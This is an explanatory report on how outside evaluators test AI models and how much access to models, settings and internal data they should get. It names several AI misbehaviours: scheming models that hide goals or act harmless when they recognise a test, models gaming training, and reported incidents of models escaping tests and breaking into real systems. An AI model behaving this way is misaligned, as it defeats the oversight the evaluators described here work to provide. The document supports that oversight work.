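# Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies' evaluation suites and production models

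## What outside evaluators test, and what they can be given

AI companies test their own models before release and report a selection of the results, usually in documents they call system cards. Readers mostly have to take those results on trust. An outside evaluator, also called an auditor, assessor or third party, is a person or organisation that tests a company's models without working for the company. Many outside evaluators pay for the public service and send it questions, as any customer would. Fewer sign a contract and receive things the public never sees, such as an unreleased model or the company's internal test reports.

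Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessment still relies on public products and public information. Such sources rarely reveal the exact conditions of a company's test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. The paper uses "auditing" more strictly, to mean third parties checking a developer's safety and security claims with deep, secure access to non-public information.

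Outside evaluators can repeat a company's own tests to check the results, or run tests the company did not design. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes both approaches, along with a supporting role in which outsiders provide extra expertise. To repeat a test, evaluators need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. According to the Forum, they might rerun a whole suite when the risks are high and resources permit, but they more often repeat only the tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold.

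### An evaluation suite, and one question from it

An evaluation suite is a set of test tasks with the code that runs them, the rules that score them and, often, reference answers. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, names the parts. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader, which may be ordinary code, another model or a human, scores the attempt. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including any reasoning and tool use. The harness is the software that runs everything and adds up the scores. Anthropic defines a suite more narrowly, as only the collection of tasks. The difference matters if a company promises to share its suite, because nobody can reproduce a score from the questions alone.

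The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows how the parts of an evaluation fit together. Its dataset pairs the question "What attributes should I set on cookies for strong security?" with a target answer, "secure samesite and httponly". Inspect sends the model the question, preceded by a system message telling it to answer in a few words as a computer security expert, and stores the reply. Exact matching would fail a correct answer in different words, so Inspect makes a second call, to a grading model, which compares the reply with the target and returns a verdict. The average of the verdicts over all the questions is the sort of figure that appears in a system card.

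Several choices in that short chain can change the score. A different system message may produce fuller answers. Inspect has the model under test grade its own work unless the tester names another grader. Replies also vary from run to run, so the number of attempts matters. If a model passes a task with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one pass in *k* tries (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, while its chance of passing every time (pass^k) is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.75 and three tries, these are about 98% and 42%. If an outside evaluator measures 42% where the company reported 98%, the difference may be due only to the scoring rule.

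Tests of agents, models that carry out a job over many steps, have more components. In another of UK AISI's examples, the model uses a command shell and Python on an isolated Linux machine to find a hidden string of text. The code allows three submissions and thirty messages. A tester who raises either limit may get a higher score from the same model.

Both examples measure capability, or what a model can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The test input might be a request for self-harm instructions, or an innocent question about the right dose of a drug, where a bad answer could hurt someone. The two kinds of test call for different versions of the model. An evaluator testing whether a model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous wants a version that does not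 refuse, but needs the version ordinary people use to test how it responds when they ask about medicine.

### The parts of a production model

The production model is the model as users meet it. Its core is the weights, the numbers learned in training. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at some point in training. Outsiders who test before a release may well get an early checkpoint, as GPT-5's testers did according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The production model also includes other parts, most of which the company can change without retraining.

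The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before each conversation. An evaluator who can read it can sometimes tell whether a model failed a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because the prompt prohibited an answer.

Sampling settings govern how the model picks its words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each candidate token *i* it computes a score *z_i*, a logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

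p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the more likely token has an 88% chance at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens: top_k keeps the *k* most likely, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should in principle give the same answer every time, because of effects such as how a provider batches requests on its servers, as government institutes warn in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026).

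Reasoning effort sets how much work a model does before it answers. The text it writes during that work is its chain of thought, which companies often hide from the public or show only in summary. More effort generally gives better results at a higher cost, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science names advanced mathematics as a field where the gain can be large. Tools, such as web search or a machine to run code on, let the model do more with the same weights. So does the scaffold, which is the program that gives an agent its tools and feeds the results back to it.

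Safeguards are the measures that limit harmful use: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. A filter is a separate program, so a company can switch it off for one tester. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so an evaluator who wants to test without it needs another version of the model.

The same model can also show materially different capabilities from one provider to the next, because some providers store the weights at lower precision to save money (quantisation) or accept only shorter inputs.

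Engineers use "parameters" to mean both a model's weights, as in "a model with 70 billion parameters", and settings such as temperature, which are called "sampling parameters". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the word both ways. A demand that outsiders be free to vary a model's parameters could therefore mean letting them change the temperature or letting them retrain the model.

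Evaluators have to request access to each part separately. Control over the temperature doesn't include access to the weights. An evaluator with a copy of the weights could choose any temperature, but couldn't rebuild the production model without the company's system prompt, tools and filters. Companies also withdraw some settings from all users. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, documentation from a reseller of model access, lists temperature, top_p and top_k as no longer supported for Claude Opus 4.7 and says the service will ignore them. Anyone who wanted to repeat an old temperature-zero test on that model would have to ask Anthropic for access to the setting.

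### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

An evaluator with black-box access sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. This is enough to run the cookie question or try out jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Charnock and colleagues also count access to unreleased checkpoints, raw chains of thought and the option of turning off filters as black-box methods, so black-box access in their scheme can go well beyond what a customer gets. Reading the chain of thought can expose evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may have recognised a test even if it never wrote that it had.

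Grey-box access also lets evaluators see some of the model's internals, most commonly log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token. If a model gives a 70% probability to the right letter on a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who can only sample answers has to ask many times to estimate that figure, and after 100 tries the estimate still has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. An evaluator with log-probabilities can get the 70% from a single response.

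White-box access gives an evaluator full access to a model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a text) and its gradients, which show how a result would change if the weights changed slightly. The evaluator can then alter activations in the middle of an answer to see whether a hidden behaviour appears, or look for an internal signal associated with lying. The evaluator can work through an interface to the company's servers or on the company's premises, so the company doesn't have to hand over a copy of the model.

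The line between grey-box and white-box access is partly a convention. Charnock and colleagues classify a limited view of activations as grey-box, along with fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on the evaluator's own data. They classify full access to activations as white-box, along with fine-tuning with a custom loss function, where the evaluator also chooses the quantity that training minimises.

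### Helpful-only models, documents, logs and training data

Much of what evaluators ask for, such as a helpful-only model, has little to do with how much of the model's internals they can see. A helpful-only model is trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so testers can tell whether a model is unable to do a task or just refuses to. OpenAI gave one to a panel of biology experts before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts worked through their own scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice.

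Logs of the company's own test runs let an outsider check whether a model scored low because it couldn't do the task, because it refused, or because the test was broken. Access to the training data would let an outsider check whether it contains the test questions, since training on them can inflate a model's score.

Outside evaluators can review a company's documents without running any tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, worked partly this way when it examined a risk report by Anthropic. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers can also get much less. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers a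 later report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They add that Anthropic had the right to redact their text before publication but did not use it.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues sort these possibilities into model access, model information and time. Model access runs from black box to white box. Model information covers training data, deployment configurations, the company's own evaluations and its safety measures. Time matters because proper elicitation is slow. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance on a test through better prompts, tools, more computation or further training. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to explore on a handful of questions, tune their methods on 70 to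 80% of the set, and compute the final score on the 20 to 30% they held back.

More of one aspect can partly make up for less of another. For instance, log-probabilities save time by reducing the number of runs an evaluator needs. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, is very hard to find from outputs alone, however many documents the evaluator has read.

Charnock and colleagues build three access levels from the three aspects. They link the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify the details.

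| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; the filters themselves |
| Training data | Topics included and left out; areas of safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents; how the company selected the data |
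| Deployment | System prompt; tools and permissions | Sampling settings; connections to tools and data | Design of the agent scaffold |
| Company's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; collections of attack prompts; staff access rules |
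| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Term in the EU code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability; releases that hinge on the results |

AL1 is more demanding than it sounds. The paper labels the information in AL1 "minimal", but elsewhere it classes the safeguard details included there as substantial. AL1's 20 business days are also far more than evaluators were getting. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which was too short to meet even this lowest level. Control over sampling appears only at AL2, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all offered some of it before. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today. In January 2026 they knew of no outside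 evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. How they match the levels to the code's wording is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the code allows others.

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are a separate scale with a similar abbreviation. They grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Greater access contributes to a higher level, but the highest level also requires that auditors be able to rule out material deception by the company.

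### Who the outside evaluators are

METR is the nonprofit that appears most often in company documents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR also provided an early example of an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company on its equipment with some of the access its staff have. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) described such exercises as a way to develop good practice for embedding evaluators.

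Companies also do this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators, alongside the biosecurity group SecureBio. The security company Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes the results for each new model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports.

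Government institutes, including Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models and write guidance for other testers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from CAISI's parent agency NIST, invited comment on a draft guide in early 2026. NIST has since started a programme that tests models on unseen data, according to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* in the trade outlet PYMNTS.

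Academics have mostly worked with what is public. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University ran five safety benchmarks on 24 models for *HELM Safety* (2024), because each developer was reporting a narrow and idiosyncratic selection of tests. They also complained that the wider research community could not corroborate the results of evaluators who had been given access before release. Rival companies can also act as outside evaluators. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models.

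### Chronology

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 after outside groups have tested early checkpoints.
- November 2024: Governments found the network of AI safety institutes that later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, whose chain of thought several outside testers have read directly.
- 28 October 2025: METR publishes its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk.
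- February to March 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI take part in METR's pilot assessment of their internal models.
- 25 March 2026: METR reports on its test of Anthropic's internal monitoring.
- July 2026: NIST's blind-data programme opens in the wake of reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as PYMNTS noted.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses three cases of Claude models getting into real computer systems during tests, which it revisits in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
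- September 2026: Anthropic pledges stronger outside assessment, which by mid-October means employee-like access for a team from METR.

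## Three positions on how much access outsiders should have

Nearly everyone in this debate wants some outside testing, but they disagree about how much outsiders should see, who should decide, and whether deep access for a few evaluators is worth more than ordinary access for many. Some would let independent specialists see almost everything that a company's own safety staff see. The large developers have mostly preferred to choose what each evaluator gets, based on the risk. A looser group of critics thinks deep access for a handful of organisations is the wrong goal. The camps overlap. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders "employee level" access in September 2026, and ten days later the company published principles describing narrower access.

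### Deep access for independent specialists

Companies could publish longer system cards, but some of what an outsider needs to know would help competitors or attackers if it became public. Brundage and colleagues build their case for auditing on this problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many of the facts that decide whether an advanced AI system is safe are confidential for good reasons, and it takes an expert to interpret them.
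2. Experience in other industries gives the public good reason to distrust companies that check their own work.
3. Those industries have a solution, which is for independent auditors to read the confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on.
4. AI developers should therefore open their non-public information to independent auditors, under strict security.

According to the paper, AI systems currently get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food. Secrecy has not prevented scrutiny elsewhere, since companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who try to break into a company's systems at its request.

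The auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because they worry about "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model that passes every test might still be dangerous if thieves can steal its weights or the company's staff use it without proper monitoring. An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

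Few audits could cover all of that today, so the paper grades them on a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for every company whose model is less than about a year behind the leaders. They want the most advanced companies to soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further in the same direction but are not yet feasible, so the paper calls for research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

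An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. To keep auditors honest, they propose disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

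Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, adds an argument about timing. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three reasons why this is not enough:

- Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. By then, a model with goals its developers did not intend could have started running unauthorised copies of itself or tampered with its successor.
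- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and a test of the model can't examine those.
- Evaluation awareness can make the results of a test misleading.

Apollo's example is the incident in which OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final checkpoint could have caught it. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta deserve credit for disclosing this incident and similar ones, but that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

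Evaluation awareness is also Apollo's main reason for wanting access to a model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless throughout an evaluation, so evaluators need white-box methods as well. The think tank IAPS likewise finds in *Evaluation Awareness* that outside evaluators, including Apollo, METR and the US government's CAISI, lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

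Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the most detailed version of the timing argument. The paper is concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. A scheming model could pass final testing if it avoided obvious misbehaviour whenever its developers could oversee it effectively, and if they understood its reasoning too poorly to predict its behaviour in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint might have been easier to catch because, for example, it might have reasoned openly about gaming its training before later training hid that reasoning and left the goal in place.

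Well-meant repairs could have this effect. Staff might notice alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and train it on examples of nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times in effect trains the model to write reassuring thoughts. To find that out, an outsider would need a record of what staff saw and changed. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review the decisions a company made during training. It also argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for a problem that users can't see.

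Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, which is the weak point in its case. It also accepts that nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind emerge outside an experiment. It thinks the possibility is serious enough to start building the practice now, and it intends to carry out such assessments itself.

### The September 2026 pledges and the Hinton-backed letter

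Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted much of this position on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay calls on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A promise to slow down is hard to believe if outsiders can't check it, so Amodei's first step is for each company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Nolan (2026) reported the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

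Amodei also conceded that Anthropic still chooses "what to include and omit" in its model cards and risk reports, even though they run to hundreds of pages. This supports the case against self-reporting, and *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) picked it out as the most important admission in Amodei's essay. Anthropic later said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Evaluators would see information too sensitive to publish, such as details of computing power and training, and would report evidence and conclusions about the risks.

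Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the idea, The News International reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the pilot OpenAI announced in November falls far short of Altman's promise.

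The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's own institute, responded on 18 September with an open letter. More than a hundred people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some of the signatories work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, among them METR, SecureBio and Transluce. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

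- Independence: AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Variety: each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
- Openness: evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect things such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
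- Protection from retaliation: a company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their money.
- Access: evaluators get what the company's own senior risk assessors get, including systems, data, office space and private conversations with staff. Customers' data is an exception.

The signatories see embedded evaluators as an addition to other oversight. They also ask for more public transparency and broader access for independent researchers, which is much of what the critics of deep access want.

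### Access on the developer's terms

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, written a year before the pledges, is the fullest statement of how large developers have wanted outside testing to work. It describes practices that its members use or have considered, and it doesn't present them as rules. In its account, outsiders complement a company's internal safety work and never replace it. The reasons scattered through the report add up to an argument:

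1. The people who built a system know it best, so outsiders are most useful where they bring independence or expertise that the company lacks.
2. Access is costly. It exposes secrets and takes up time and computing power.
3. The value of outside testing varies from model to model, and few organisations can do it rigorously and securely.
4. The developer should therefore decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep they go, according to the risk.

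Apollo Research, which wants much deeper access, accepts much of the first premise. It writes in its proposal for assessing training runs that developers have substantially more context and expertise on their own runs than outsiders could feasibly build up. An outsider with full access but no background may need weeks to learn what an engineer on the project could explain in an afternoon. Frontier Model Forum members see outside help as especially useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where the company may lack the data or knowledge to run a good test. In 2025, OpenAI gave another reason for inviting outsiders: they offer some protection against a company's tendency to confirm what it already believes.

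Apollo also distinguishes between two kinds of secrets. Some, such as training data, are valuable only in bulk, so a company can protect them by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves those machines. Others, such as a detail of a training algorithm, fit into a sentence or two, and network controls can't protect them once an evaluator has learned them. The usual protection is a non-disclosure agreement, and a developer may reasonably decide that some evaluators don't need to know these secrets.

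Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect. An evaluator who gives test questions to a developer can no longer be sure that the model has never seen them. Bucknall and colleagues see a need for arrangements that let an evaluator test a model without either party having to disclose everything.

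Repeating a company's tests in full also takes substantial computing power, and the Forum admits that the necessary documentation is often hard to provide. Testing the final model can delay its release. Apollo calls this delay the biggest practical objection to testing before deployment, but expects that assessments during training could avoid it.

Scoped access can still involve serious scrutiny, and some of the most useful reviews need no access to the model at all. For example, a reviewer can ask whether "capture the flag" exercises, such as UK AISI's search for a hidden string, measure real hacking ability or only skill at puzzles. The Forum thinks such reviews are most valuable early, while the company can still change the test. Reviewers can also follow a company's reasoning from its results to a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development",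 and look for weak inferences or unstated assumptions.

Targeted checks of the company's own work may be enough for models far from any danger threshold. For models close to a threshold, the Forum sees a benefit in adding assessors who use their own methods. It also warns that the field has no technical standards for these evaluations, which makes it hard to compare results from different assessors.

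OpenAI developed this approach in the principles it published on 22 September 2026 (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). The principles rest on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence, along with its conditions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state the uncertainties and the remaining risk.

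OpenAI expects several assessors to examine different parts of a safety case according to their expertise. Some would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Others would use grey-box access to test whether OpenAI's safeguards withstand jailbreaks and prevent the model from giving meaningful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

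OpenAI's document is more ambitious than the Forum's report. It covers training and internal use, and OpenAI says assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and find risks it has missed. Companies would still get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. A developer can defend both terms on safety grounds, since attackers could use a report on an unfixed weakness to exploit it.

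### Doubts about deep access for a few

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, put the main objection into the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The article asks how to make sure that the results are useful now that leading companies have committed to letting evaluators in. The people who share this concern don't form a single camp, and several of them have no objection to embedded evaluators. Their premises fit together into a case for different priorities:

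1. Access produces evidence only if the evaluator runs a good test, and good tests are scarce.
2. If outsiders can't repeat a result, they have to take it on trust, whoever produced it.
3. A few chosen evaluators will miss problems that a large and varied group would find.
4. Evaluators who need a company's permission to work are poorly placed to confront it.
5. Public tests and protection for many independent testers should therefore come before deep access for a few organisations.

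*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) supports the first premise with an example from biology. A paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, based on a laboratory test showing that treated cells contain less of it. But the test doesn't show that production fell, because the cells might be making as much of the protein as before and breaking it down faster. Batalis argues that safety evaluations are experiments too, and that readers should ask what the evaluators measured and which claims the measurement supports. A model that answers virology questions correctly has shown knowledge of virology, but not that it could guide a novice through laboratory work. Even an evaluator with the model's weights would need a suitable test to find out whether it could.

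*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) says that a suitable test requires designing tasks that reflect real expertise in the field, scoring them reliably and checking that the results support the conclusions. The paper, co-written by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, argues that private methods, code and data make this work harder for others to scrutinise or build on. If builders share their tasks and tools, newcomers can spend their effort on expertise and validation instead of starting from nothing. This argument for openness doesn't rule out embedding, and Hugging Face itself was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming one of its evaluators.

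In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) also values repeatability. Taylor, who set up the US government's CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, contrasts two events from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently, while a series of disclosures revealed that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Taylor wants public, standardised testing tools so that people can check powerful systems consistently against safety benchmarks they can read and understand. An embedded evaluator's report would not meet that standard if it rested on material nobody else could see. The Stanford researchers behind HELM Safety had the same complaint about evaluators with early access to models.

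Another position focuses on researchers who already test models without a contract. They often break a company's terms of service because they have to provoke harmful behaviour to study it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action discourages people from doing this work. They considered companies' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the programmes are not independent of the companies. They asked developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules.

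A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) compared AI with software security, where outsiders have long had established ways to report flaws, sometimes for a reward. It proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a private report to a single company leaves the rest exposed.

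Supporters of deep access accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers and developers to protect good-faith testing, provided that testers follow established practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability for harm. The disagreement is mostly about priority. A safe harbour would help thousands of people who have only the public product, but it wouldn't give them access to an unreleased model or a record of its training.

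The most hostile critics focus on the relationship between evaluators and companies. In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Gabriel Alfour describes evaluators as subordinates who depend on companies for access to their models and hope to be useful to them. Alfour contrasts this with clear standards that companies would have to obey. The Torchbearer Community, which Alfour co-founded, adds that companies also control the timing of evaluations and the terms of non-disclosure agreements, and that the two sides share staff and a culture. Brundage, for instance, worked at OpenAI before founding an institute to promote auditing. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported wider doubts about the field's independence.

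Some of the suspicion concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It has supplied staff and funding to AI safety organisations, and people close to it have also worked at the AI companies. An evaluator can be financially independent of a company and still share its assumptions about which dangers matter. Critics worry that evaluators from this background will look hardest for loss of control and engineered pandemics, and pay less attention to discrimination or bad medical advice. The Hinton-backed letter's call for several organisations with different viewpoints partly responds to this worry, as does the inclusion of social harms in the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

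Even a fully independent evaluator might change nothing. The Torchbearer Community argues that a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation yet forces a company to stop because of an evaluation. Amodei's comparison with banking is weak on this point, because a bank supervisor has a regulator's legal powers and METR does not. In October, Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Apollo, which shares some of this concern, warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

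### The factual questions on which the positions differ

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much commercial secrecy the public should tolerate. Many others depend on facts:

- How much do test results change when someone varies the temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt or tools? If the changes are large, outsiders need control over the settings to check a company's figures. If they are small, ordinary customer access is enough for many checks.
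- Does deeper access reveal problems that a model's outputs hide? Apollo expects that it does. The developers' case for scoping is stronger if the extra findings are rare or confined to the most capable models.
- Can companies and outsiders share evaluation suites without spoiling them? Ghosh and colleagues want tasks and methods in the open, while Bucknall and colleagues stress that evaluators have reason to keep some tests private.
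- Can an outsider confirm that the model under test is the one customers use? If not, even a thorough audit may describe a system that nobody uses, and a public benchmark has the same weakness.
- How often do outside tests lead to leaks, theft or accidents? Developers cite these risks as a reason to limit access. Supporters of auditing reply that other industries manage similar ones.
- Do the terms of access change what evaluators find and publish? Alfour thinks dependence on the companies compromises the whole enterprise, whereas the signatories of the September letter believe that the right conditions can protect evaluators' independence.
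- What can laws and governments require? The answer determines whether deep access can outlast a company's goodwill, whether independent testers can get legal protection, and whether anyone has to act on a bad result.

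## How far test results change when settings are varied

Changing settings can leave a test result unchanged or move it by tens of percentage points. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the biggest shifts came from larger token budgets on long, hard tasks and from safety filters that blocked whole categories of questions. Changing the temperature or system prompt moved average scores less, but for a sizeable minority of requests it changed whether a model refused.

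### Temperature and random seed

A higher temperature makes a model pick its less likely options more often. Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a dangerous request, and its score for refusing is 4 units higher than its score for the harmful answer. At temperature *T*, the temperature formula then gives the harmful answer a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)):

| Temperature | Probability of the harmful answer | Chance of at least one in 100 tries |
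|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 99.9% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but one who asks a hundred times will probably get the harmful answer at least once. This example only illustrates the mechanism, because real replies contain many tokens and a model can switch between refusing and complying partway through.

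*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how temperature and random seed affect real refusals. Four small models whose weights anyone can download were each given 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five seeds at each. (A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws.) A grading model labelled all 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 runs. When only the seed changed, labels differed for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

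Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of responses, so more randomness did not mean more harm overall. The formula allows for this, because a higher temperature makes a model comply more often with requests it normally refuses but also refuse more of those it normally answers. Larsen suggests another reason, that answers at high temperatures may be too incoherent to count as help.

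For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, a single response matched the majority verdict of five responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. A company and an outside evaluator who each run each request once could therefore reach different verdicts on many requests, even with identical settings.

Some of the instability came from the grading model. When Qwen 2.5 7B, another tested model, gave five identical responses to a request, the grader still labelled them inconsistently 5.8% of the time. Treating partial answers as refusals cut the average share of requests whose labels changed from 24.9% to 11.4%. Larsen did not test large commercial models, which may give more consistent results.

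### Reasoning effort

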